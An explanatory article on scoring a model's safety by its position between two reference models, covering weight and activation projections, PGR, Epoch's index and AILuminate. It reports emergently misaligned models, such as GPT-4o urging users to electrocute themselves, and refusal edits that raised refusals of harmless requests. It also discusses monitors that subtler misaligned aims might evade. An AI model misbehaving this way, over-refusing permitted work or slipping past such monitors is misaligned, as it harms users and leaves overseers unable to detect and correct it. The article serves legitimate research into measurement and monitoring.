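# Measuring a Model's Safety by Its Position Between Two Reference Models

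## What does it mean to place a model between two reference models?

A position score shows where an AI model lies between two other models on some measurement. Researchers use such scores because a safety measurement is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 7% of the prompts in a test. Researchers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model's latest round of training damaged it or left its behavior much the same. Now suppose the version from before that training gives harmful answers to 4% of the same prompts, and a copy that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave does so on 12%. The tested model has therefore moved toward the misbehaving copy but is still closer to its earlier version.

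The two comparison models are the reference models, or anchors. The measured value of each one fixes an end of the scale. With *a* for the value of the first anchor, *b* for the value of the second and *x* for the value of the tested model, the position score is

p = (x − a) / (b − a)

In the example, p = (7 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.375, so the model is three-eighths of the way from the first anchor to the second. The first anchor always scores 0 and the second 1. Units cancel, so percentages and fractions give the same result, and swapping the anchors turns p into 1 − p. If both anchors have the same value, the denominator is zero and p is undefined. If their values are close, a small error in any of the three measurements changes p a lot.

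### Basic terms

A language model consists largely of its weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines these as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. They stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text, so they change with every prompt.

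Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. The base model is the model as it was before the training under study. Elsewhere the term often means a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but here a base model may well have had such training. Much of the research below uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and was introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀, adds to it the product BA of two much smaller matrices, and trains only those two. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. B starts at zero, so a LoRA run begins exactly at the base model, and BA is the change in the weights since then.

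A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known bad behavior so they can study it. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the practice with mouse studies, in which a laboratory recreates a disease to understand it. The misbehaving copy in the opening example is a model organism.

Many model organisms rely on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on narrow harmful data. Researchers first saw it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it began, among other things, to tell users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. The misbehavior must increase because of the fine-tuning, appear in prompts and in content outside the training domain, and not come from a mere loss of capability.

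The paper's own results show why the base model's misalignment rate matters. Eight models were fine-tuned on each of thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B had a misalignment rate of 13.5% before fine-tuning and 13.7% afterwards. Without the first number, a reader might blame the fine-tuning for the second.

To score such changes, Domingues and colleagues use a position score with a fixed upper end, a misbehavior rate of 100%, instead of a second model. They divide the rise in the rate by the largest rise possible. A change from 10% to 20% then scores 0.11, and a change from 50% to 60% scores 0.20. This makes behaviors with very different starting rates easier to compare, which matters for deception, where the rates before fine-tuning ran from 46% to 70%. The score now measures movement toward 100% misbehavior instead of toward a second model, so the model in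 the opening example scores only about 0.03, compared with 0.375 against the model organism.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

The score p can fall outside the range between the anchors. If the model in the example gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, it would score −0.25 because it would misbehave less than its base model. At 16%, it would score 1.5 because it would misbehave more than the model organism.

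Researchers on game-playing AI have long read their scores this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines the human-normalized score for Atari games so that a random player gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. A negative score means play worse than random, and a score above 1 suggests superhuman play. AI developers use the same arithmetic to combine many benchmarks into one score. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the lower reference is a model whose performance the company aims to meet or exceed, and the upper reference is a stronger model that serves as the current target. Reflection does not clip scores that fall below 0 or above 1. It switched to stronger upper references during development, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references.

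In safety work, a score above 1 shows that a model organism's behavior is not the worst possible. In one experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took a small set of directions from a misaligned organism's activations and injected them into the untouched model. The rate of broad misalignment rose with the dose and exceeded the organism's.

A model can also land inside the range on one measure and far outside it on another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which made it broadly misaligned. The paper then steered the misaligned copy toward honesty with two methods, StTP and StMP, which altered the copy's activations as it ran, using a vector from the aligned model. The table gives the measurements and the resulting positions, with the aligned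 model as the first anchor and the misaligned copy as the second.

| Measure | Aligned model | Misaligned copy | StTP copy | Position of StTP copy | StMP copy | Position of StMP copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 0.59 | 20.8% | 0.51 |
| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 0.71 | 60.6 | 0.71 |
| Honesty on the MASK test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | −2.29 | 74.6% | −1.81 |

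The formula also works for the last two rows, where the misaligned copy has the lower value, because the denominator becomes negative. Measured by its rate of misaligned answers, the StTP copy is somewhat past the midpoint on the way to the misaligned anchor. Measured by honesty, it lies beyond the aligned anchor by more than twice the gap between the anchors. That figure is large partly because the anchors are only 10.1 points of honesty apart, and steering moved the copy by more than three times that much. A position depends on the measure used, so "0.59 of the way to misaligned" is incomplete unless the measure is named.

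### Position in weights and activations

Researchers can measure a model's position from its test results, weights or activations. Test results come closest to what users will see, but researchers have to generate and judge answers to many prompts. Comparing weights requires no prompts, while comparing activations requires prompts but no answers. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, for instance, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran 115 neutral prompts through each model they checked, read one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them into a single list of numbers.

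A test rate is one number, whereas a model's weights or averaged activations form a vector: a list of thousands or billions of numbers. One vector can differ from another in as many directions as it has entries, so the formula has to pick out the part of the difference that points from one anchor toward the other. Let *d* be the second anchor's vector minus the first anchor's, and let *t* be the tested model's vector minus the first anchor's. For weights, when the first anchor is the base model, *t* is the tested model's task vector, its weights after fine-tuning minus those before. For activations, *d* is an activation direction, and *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes it as the mean activations of a misaligned model minus those of an aligned one. In both cases the position score is

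p = (t · d) / (d · d)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If each vector has a single entry, the formula reduces to (x − a) / (b − a).

Geometrically, the formula finds the point nearest to the tested model on the straight line through the two anchors. That point lies at p·d from the first anchor. The remainder, t − p·d, is the part of the model's difference from the first anchor that is perpendicular to the line. Its length is the off-line distance, and p contains no information about it.

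The off-line distance can be large. Suppose that t has length 5, d has length 4, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Then t · d = 5 × 4 × 0.6 = 12 and d · d = 4 × 4 = 16, so the position is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The nearest point on the line is three-quarters of the way from the first anchor to the second, or 0.75 × 4 = 3 units from the first. By Pythagoras, the off-line distance is √(5² − 3²) = 4, the same as the distance between the anchors. The model is 5 units from the first anchor and about 4.1 from the second, while a model at 0.75 on the line itself would be 3 units from the first and only 1 from the second.

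Some researchers report the cosine between t and d instead of the position p. The position equals the cosine times the length of t divided by the length of d, which here is 0.6 × 5 / 4 = 0.75. The cosine measures whether a model moved in the direction of the second anchor, but not how far it moved. For example, a tiny change directly toward the second anchor has a cosine of 1 and a position close to 0.

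*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) produces models with an off-line distance of exactly zero by merging a model organism back toward its base model. Each weight of the merged model is (1 − q) times the base model's weight plus q times the organism's, which puts the merged model at position q on the line. With LoRA, this means multiplying the trained addition BA by q. Ordinary training does not guarantee an off-line distance of zero, because the line is a single direction in a space with billions of dimensions.

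If a test yields only one rate, all models fall on the same line, so there is no distance from that line to compute. The model may still differ from both reference models in ways the test does not measure.

### Three assumptions

Anyone who reads a position score as a measure of safety assumes that the anchors represent what they are meant to represent. A model organism usually stands in for a model that went wrong in ordinary training and deployment. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who study model organisms take this resemblance for granted, and they give reasons to doubt it. They compared two organisms that both showed the same harmless quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary chat messages normally, while the other broke down and repeated itself. The two would serve equally well as an upper anchor for the rate of the quirk, but in weights or activations, the difference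 between the damaged organism and its base model would include the damage as well as the quirk. A commenter on the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* also doubted that early organisms provide strong evidence of how things will go in practice, but thought them a good place to start.

Model organisms that depend on emergent misalignment have a further weakness. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the apparently rapid return to good behavior in their experiments disappeared once they controlled for response length.

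The safe anchor can be just as doubtful. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests relative to an official release, which serves as the aligned reference. The reference for the Gemma family complied with 23.0% of harmful requests, while another Gemma variant complied with only 7.6%. On a scale based on test results, that variant would score below 0, beyond the safe end. Its activations suggested the opposite, because on direct harmful requests they matched the reference's refusal direction less well than the reference's own activations did. Huang and colleagues still kept the official release as the reference. They caution that every reference gets the same default score however often it complies, so the score is not a probability of safety.

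A position score also assumes that behavior changes evenly between the anchors. For weights, a merged model at 0.5 would have to show about half of the organism's extra misbehavior, but the merging formula doesn't ensure this. (A related property, linear mode connectivity, concerns whether a model's loss, its error on the training task, stays low all along the line.) For test results, a rise from 4% to 6% would have to matter as much as a rise from 10% to 12%. The assumption can also fail for activations. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of their models' weights instead of a LoRA addition, the activations stopped drifting farther within ten training steps. After that, the distance they had moved no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

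The remaining assumption is that whatever lies off the line does not matter, but Nghiem and colleagues found a clear exception. They tracked their models along directions for seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, and found that a single axis captured 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning had moved them. They derived this axis from many training runs instead of two anchors, but placing a model on it takes the same kind of projection. Two runs of a Llama model ended up at nearly the same distance along the axis. The run on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, below the researchers' 6% threshold for calling a model dangerous, while the run on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time. The researchers could tell the two runs apart only by using the full profile of seven traits.

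## How is the position worked out from test results?

When each model's test result is a single number, the position score is p = (x − a) / (b − a), where x is the result of the model being measured and a and b are the results of the two reference models. The difficult part is choosing the reference models and making their results comparable with x. Three published scales differ in how they do this. Performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how much a model learns from an unreliable teacher, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates general capability, are both position scores. AILuminate, which grades the safety of chatbots, compares each system with one reference instead of two.

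### Performance gap recovered

PGR comes from research on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings become unreliable once people can't tell good work from bad. In work first released in 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute for this problem, in which a small model supervises a large one. For each task they trained three models:

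1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. They then collected its predictions on new examples, mistakes included, to use as labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. They called its test result the strong ceiling.

All three models take the same test, and the score is

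PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the position score with the weak supervisor as the first anchor and the ceiling model as the second. A student scores 0 if it only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels, so a higher score is better here. Researchers on machine unlearning use a similar ratio called oracle-gap recovery. In 2026, experiments in which AI agents did weak-to-strong research themselves used PGR as the score.

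Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis and commonsense reasoning, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. With the smallest supervisor, the median was about 25%. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised the median to nearly 80%. Even then, GPT-4 performed only close to the level of GPT-3.5.

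Results were much worse on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

The chess results also show how a position can fall even when the tested model hasn't become worse. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, because a larger student has a higher ceiling, which increases the denominator. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the student solves 30%. If the student's ceiling is 50%, PGR is 0.33. If a larger student also solves 30% but has a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 0.17.

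The ceiling model needs the same advantages as the student, apart from the labels. In reward modeling, the student did best with an extra round of training on unlabeled text, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model that training too. Otherwise, the extra training would have raised the student's score, and the gain would have been wrongly attributed to weak supervision.

Researchers need correct answers to compute PGR, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. They have these answers in an experiment but wouldn't have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They can therefore use PGR to compare training methods in advance, but not to check a superhuman model on the tasks where it needs supervision.

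### PGR above 1

Later work has reported students that outperform the ceiling. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise the larger Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ordinary weak-to-strong training gave 75.20% accuracy and a PGR of 7.19%.

They then changed the training data. The weak model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered consistently enough. After training on these, the student answered the discarded questions itself, and the researchers again kept the consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets. Its accuracy was 81.50% and its PGR was 120.50%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same method reached a PGR of 121.28% with the Llama models and 126.83% with a pair of DeepSeek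 models. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek student stayed below the ceiling, at 90.04%.

These results are possible because the "ceiling" is the performance measured after one training run on correct answers, and a different set of training examples can produce a better model. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as intuitively corresponding to the strong model applying its full capabilities, but a PGR of 1.2 shows that this run did not bring out everything the strong model could do. This alone does not show that weak supervision is better than correct supervision, because the ceiling model might also have improved with filtering and a second round of training.

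The two papers also used different lower anchors. Shi and colleagues used a ready-made chat model as the weak supervisor instead of fine-tuning a small model on the task. Because the papers' scales differ, a PGR of 80% in one can't be compared directly with a PGR of 90% in the other.

For the GSM8K experiment with Llama, the published accuracies and PGRs also imply anchors of about 74.80% for the weak model and 80.36% for the ceiling model, a gap of only 5.56 percentage points. The student beat the ceiling by 1.14 points, or about 15 of the 1,319 test problems.

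### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PGR requires all three models to take the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, can compare models that took different tests. It measures capability rather than safety, but it is an unusually clear example of how two models can fix the units of a scale.

The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and builds on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

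expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The log-odds of the score, log(score / (1 − score)), equal α(C − D), so they rise in a straight line with capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results.

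The estimates have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Celsius faced the same problem with temperature, and the freezing and boiling points of water settled it. Epoch uses two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

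The fraction is the position score, so p = (ECI − 130) / 20. The table converts some of Epoch AI's published scores to position scores.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 95.96 | 85.58 to 103.37 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 | −0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none | 0 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 0.98 |
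| GPT-5 | 150 | none | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 1.62 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was beyond it by more than half the gap between the anchors. The arithmetic still works because the index has no maximum.

Epoch warns, however, that other quantities need not be linear in ECI units. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Going from 130 to 150 takes four doublings, so the upper anchor's time horizon would be 16 times the lower anchor's. A model at 140 is halfway between the anchors on the index, but its time horizon would be 4 times the lower anchor's, which is only (4 − 1) / (16 − 1) = 0.2 of the way from the lower anchor's time horizon to the upper anchor's.

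Benchmark scores don't rise evenly with the index either. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a steep slope, Epoch's formula gives expected scores of about 4% at an ECI of 130, 25% at 140 and 72% at 150. The model at 140 is halfway between the other two on the index, but less than a third of the way between them in test scores.

The values can also change after publication. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results for one model may slightly move the scores of others, and Epoch may revisit the two calibration points. A comment on the post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* specifies that the upper anchor is GPT-5 (medium). The setting matters because the same model can perform differently at another one.

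A safety index built this way would need more than one scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context.

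### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the official test contains 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. A group of AI models judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. The tested system's score, S, is the percentage of its answers judged to violate them.

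To turn this percentage into a grade, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*. The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. Overall and for each hazard, the reference score is that of whichever of the two has more violations.

| Grade | Requirement |
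|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | S* of at least 1.5 and below 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold, which is at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers on the full test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor.

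A ratio measures the change in a model's violation rate relative to its starting point, the base model, while the position measures that change relative to the gap between the base model and a known bad outcome, the model organism. In the opening example, the base model is at 4%, the tested model at 7% and the organism at 12%. The tested model has 1.75 times as many violations as the base model, which AILuminate's scale would grade Fair if the base model were its reference. This ratio doesn't depend on the organism's rate, but the position does. It is 0.375 with the organism at 12%, 0.75 with one at 8% and 0.08 with one at 40%.

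Mathematically, S* is a position score whose first anchor is zero violations, since (x − 0) / (r − 0) = x / r. This first anchor is an ideal and not a measured model, so errors by the automated judges affect the ratio differently. Suppose the judges miss a fraction f of real violations and wrongly flag a fraction g of harmless answers. A model with a true violation rate t then has a measured rate of

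g + (1 − f − g)t

When a model is scored by its position between two measured models, g cancels in both subtractions and (1 − f − g) cancels in the division. The score is the same as it would be with perfect judges, provided the actual judges make errors at the same rates for all three models. However, g does not cancel in a ratio. If a system has a true rate of 0.5% and a reference has 1%, the true ratio is 0.5, which is graded Very Good. If the judges also flag 1% of harmless answers, the measured rates are about 1.5% and 2%, so the ratio rises to 0.75 and the grade drops to Good.

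This matters for AILuminate because its judges prioritize catching violations and so flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. Algebraically, dividing by the reference does help, but some distortion remains and pulls ratios toward 1. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span several grades.

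Replacing the reference changes old grades even if the graded systems stay the same. If the reference's violation rate falls from 2% to 1%, every ratio doubles. A system with 0.9% violations goes from Very Good to Good, and one with 1.6% goes from Good to Fair. Only Excellent is unaffected. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and see the rising standard as desirable. But a Good grade then means something different after the change, and MLCommons ties every official score to a specific release of the benchmark. To compare systems across releases, researchers need the underlying percentages, which are comparable only if the prompts and judges have stayed the same.

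If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, it would also become impossible for a system to receive Very Good, because the system would need a rate of 0.1% or less, which already qualifies it for Excellent.

Translated versions raise a similar problem. Gemma 2 9B earned a grade of Very Good in English but only Good in the French results from MLCommons. A reader can't tell from the grades alone whether Gemma had more violations in French or the reference had fewer.

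### Sampling error

All of these scales use a limited number of prompts. With 500 prompts, a rate of 7% means 35 harmful answers, and another 500 prompts of the same kind might easily produce 28 or 42. A position score combines three such rates, each with its own sampling error.

Calculus shows how much each one contributes. If x, a and b change by small amounts dx, da and db, the position changes by

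dp = [dx − (1 − p)da − p·db] / (b − a)

If the three errors are independent, their variances add up, with each weight squared:

Var(p) = [Var(x) + (1 − p)²Var(a) + p²Var(b)] / (b − a)²

For a rate r measured on n prompts, the variance is r(1 − r) / n. In the opening example with 500 prompts per model, that gives

- Var(x) = 0.07 × 0.93 / 500 = 0.000130
- Var(a) = 0.04 × 0.96 / 500 = 0.000077
- Var(b) = 0.12 × 0.88 / 500 = 0.000211

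With p = 0.375, the weights on Var(a) and Var(b) are 0.391 and 0.141. The numerator is 0.000130 + 0.000030 + 0.000030 = 0.000190. Dividing by 0.08² gives 0.0297, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.17. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.04 to 0.71, so the tested model could be anywhere from almost indistinguishable from its base model to more than two-thirds of the way to the model organism.

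More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the tested model. Even if researchers knew both anchor rates exactly, the standard error would fall only to 0.14. Extra prompts for the tested model therefore help most, although researchers placing many models on the same scale can reuse well-measured anchors. Quadrupling the number of prompts for all three models halves the standard error. With 12,000 prompts each, as many as in AILuminate's official test, the standard error would be about 0.035, and the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.44.

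The gap between the anchors has an even larger effect, because the whole error is divided by it. The table shows three cases with 500 prompts per model.

| First anchor | Tested model | Second anchor | Position | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 19% | 44% | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| 4% | 7% | 12% | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.71 |
| 4% | 5% | 6% | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.67 to 1.67 |

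In the last case, the interval includes both anchors and extends well beyond them, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the position of 0.5. Even that interval is too narrow. The formula assumes that errors are small compared with the gap, but here the gap is 2 points and its standard error is 1.4. A new sample could easily reverse the order of the anchors. Fieller's method, a standard way to find intervals for ratios, does not rely on that assumption, and in this case it gives an interval with no limits. For the 4%, 7% and 12% example, it gives about 0.03 to 0.77, which is close to the simpler formula's result but has a higher upper limit.

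Small gaps occur in practice. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models on 25 datasets. It measured performance by ROC AUC, where 1 means that a model ranks every positive example above every negative one. On four datasets, all three models scored above 0.999, so the gap was less than 0.001. The researchers excluded those four and found a positive PGR on the other 21.

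The formula also gives a standard error for the PGR of 120.50%. With a gap of 5.56 points and 1,319 problems, it is about 31 percentage points if the errors are independent, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 181%. The improvement over the original PGR of 7.19% is large, but the interval includes 100%, so this result alone doesn't establish that the student is better than the ceiling model. Similar results on MATH make the finding more plausible, although that test had only 500 problems.

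Positions outside the range between the anchors are more sensitive to errors in the anchors' scores. At p = 0.5, an error in either anchor's score shifts the position half as much as the same error in the tested model's score. At p = 3, an error in the second anchor's score shifts it three times as much. The steered Llama model is an extreme case, with an honesty position of −2.29. If the aligned model's honesty rate were 57.3% instead of 56.3%, that position would be −1.99.

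For the Epoch index, Epoch's statistical method produces many plausible sets of capabilities and rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors therefore have no interval, although their capabilities are as uncertain as those of other models. Rescaling moves their uncertainty into the other models' scores, and the effect grows with distance from the anchors. GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 17.8 for LLaMA-7B. The amount and quality of benchmark data also affect the width. GPT-4o from May 2024 is only 1.2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its interval is 6.5 points wide.

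The variance formula assumes independent errors, but researchers usually give all three models the same prompts. If a sample contains unusually provocative prompts, all three rates will tend to be too high. The weights in the formula for dp are 1, −(1 − p) and −p, which add up to zero, so an error that raises all three rates equally cancels out. Using the same prompts therefore often makes the position more precise than the formula implies. Researchers can account for this by bootstrapping. They draw prompts at random from the test with replacement, recalculate all three rates and the position, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the position varies.

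None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training. If Shi and colleagues retrained their ceiling model with a different random seed, its accuracy might change by a point. The gap between the floor and ceiling models is only 5.56 points, so a ceiling one point higher would lower the PGR from 120.5% to about 102%.

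## What can the position of a model's weights reveal?

Researchers can compare the weights of two models without running either one, which is useful when nobody knows which prompts would bring out a bad behavior. The comparison usually starts from a task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Its length shows how much the fine-tuning changed the model, and its direction depends on what the model learned.

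### Task arithmetic

Task vectors began as a tool for editing models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, added a scaled task vector τ to a model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling factor λ was chosen by testing on held-out data. If θ is the base model, λ is also the edited model's position on the line from the base model to the fine-tuned one. When λ is 1, the edited model is the same as the fine-tuned model, and when λ is negative, it lies beyond the base model, on the side away from the fine-tuned one.

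Negative scaling can weaken an unwanted behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the scaled task vector from the original model, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

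Adding task vectors combines skills. Image classifiers made by adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialized models' accuracy on average, and the best classifier made from all eight task vectors kept 91.2%. Task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with cosines close to 0, which may be why they interfered little with each other. Vectors for related tasks, such as classifying two sets of satellite images, had higher cosines. Each vector's direction also settled early in fine-tuning, so researchers may be able to measure it before training ends.

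These comparisons require models with the same architecture and normally the same starting weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the second requirement, but its method has to run the models. It describes a fine-tune by the changes in how strongly a model associates images with prompts. By this measure, different models fine-tuned on the same task had a mean cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks.

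### Contrastive weight vectors

To test whether a new fine-tune has made a model more malicious, researchers could train a copy on malicious answers and compare the two task vectors. But the copy also learns the format of the answers and the kind of question asked, and a harmless fine-tune may teach some of the same things.

The researchers Fierro and Roger deal with this by training a second copy on the opposite trait:

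1. They use a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to make the model show the trait, and collect its answers to simple questions. They collect a second set with a system prompt that asks for the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, leaving out the system prompts. Each copy therefore learns to behave that way without an instruction.
3. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first copy's. The result, w = θ₊ − θ₋, is the contrastive weight vector.
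4. For a new fine-tune with task vector τ, they compute the cosine (τ · w) / (|τ| |w|), where the bars denote length.

They trained both copies with LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than training all the weights, and they chose the amount of training that gave the lowest loss on held-out examples.

The subtraction works because much of what the copies learn is the same. Let c be the change common to both and s the change toward the trait. If the opposite answers move the model equally far the other way, the two task vectors are c + s and c − s. Subtracting the second from the first cancels c and leaves 2s.

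For example, suppose c and s are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1. A harmless fine-tune changes the model by c, and a harmful one changes it by c + s. The harmless model has a cosine of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the task vector of the malicious copy alone, and the harmful model has a cosine of 1. Researchers could easily miss such a small difference. The two models' cosines with the contrastive vector are 0 and 0.32.

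The cancellation is rarely complete. If the malicious answers are longer than the others, w will include a change toward longer answers. Random differences between the two training runs also remain in w.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* shows how large the common part can be. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the paper computed the weight direction that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. It then measured how closely the first training step on various texts matched that direction.

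| Training text | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.032 |
| Random direction, no text | 0.000003 |

Training on harmless chat looks alarming when the baseline is a random direction, and even worse than training on insecure code. Almost any training on real text will beat that baseline, so a cosine needs harmless fine-tunes as controls. It was more informative to compare the same insecure code with and without an educational framing. With the framing, the first step usually pointed less toward misalignment. The difference had the expected sign for 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, but it was only about 7% as large as the part the two versions shared.

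Researchers can also remove common changes without training an opposite model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits each task vector into a part it shares with other task vectors and a part unique to it. Subtracting only the unique part of a toxicity vector cut toxicity by 47% on one benchmark and preserved general knowledge, whereas subtracting the whole vector damaged that knowledge. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) constructs the weight change from an activation direction, without fine-tuning reference copies.

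### The emergent-misalignment test

Fierro and Roger tested their cosine on models fine-tuned on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and on models fine-tuned on control datasets. They built some "evil" vectors from answers to personality questions and others from the misalignment datasets. With a few exceptions, the cosine with an evil vector indicated which models had been trained on misalignment data.

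The vectors from personality questions are the harder test, because those questions were not part of the training under investigation. With either kind of vector, the researchers needed malicious answers only to build it, and did not have to find a prompt on which the new model misbehaved.

Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary and doubt that developers could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number. Developers could not learn from a high cosine which prompts are dangerous or what the model might do. The vector may also capture only misalignment that people can already recognize, since people have to describe the trait to produce the training answers. The weights of a model with subtler bad aims might barely move along the vector.

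Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, have the same weakness. But a probe may detect nothing until the misalignment becomes active, whereas a change in the weights is present as soon as training causes it. The weight method, though, would miss a model that reasons its way to a harmful plan while answering if training had not worsened its character. Fierro and Roger expect most serious misalignment to leave traces in the weights, at least before AI becomes broadly superintelligent.

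Adding a contrastive vector to a model's weights also changed behavioral traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These changes often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than changes made through activations. But a contrastive vector can contain more than the intended trait. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) rebuilt the method to make models refuse harmful requests and compared it with an edit restricted to a small part of the network. When both methods made models refuse harmful requests equally often, the contrastive vector almost always caused more refusals of harmless ones.

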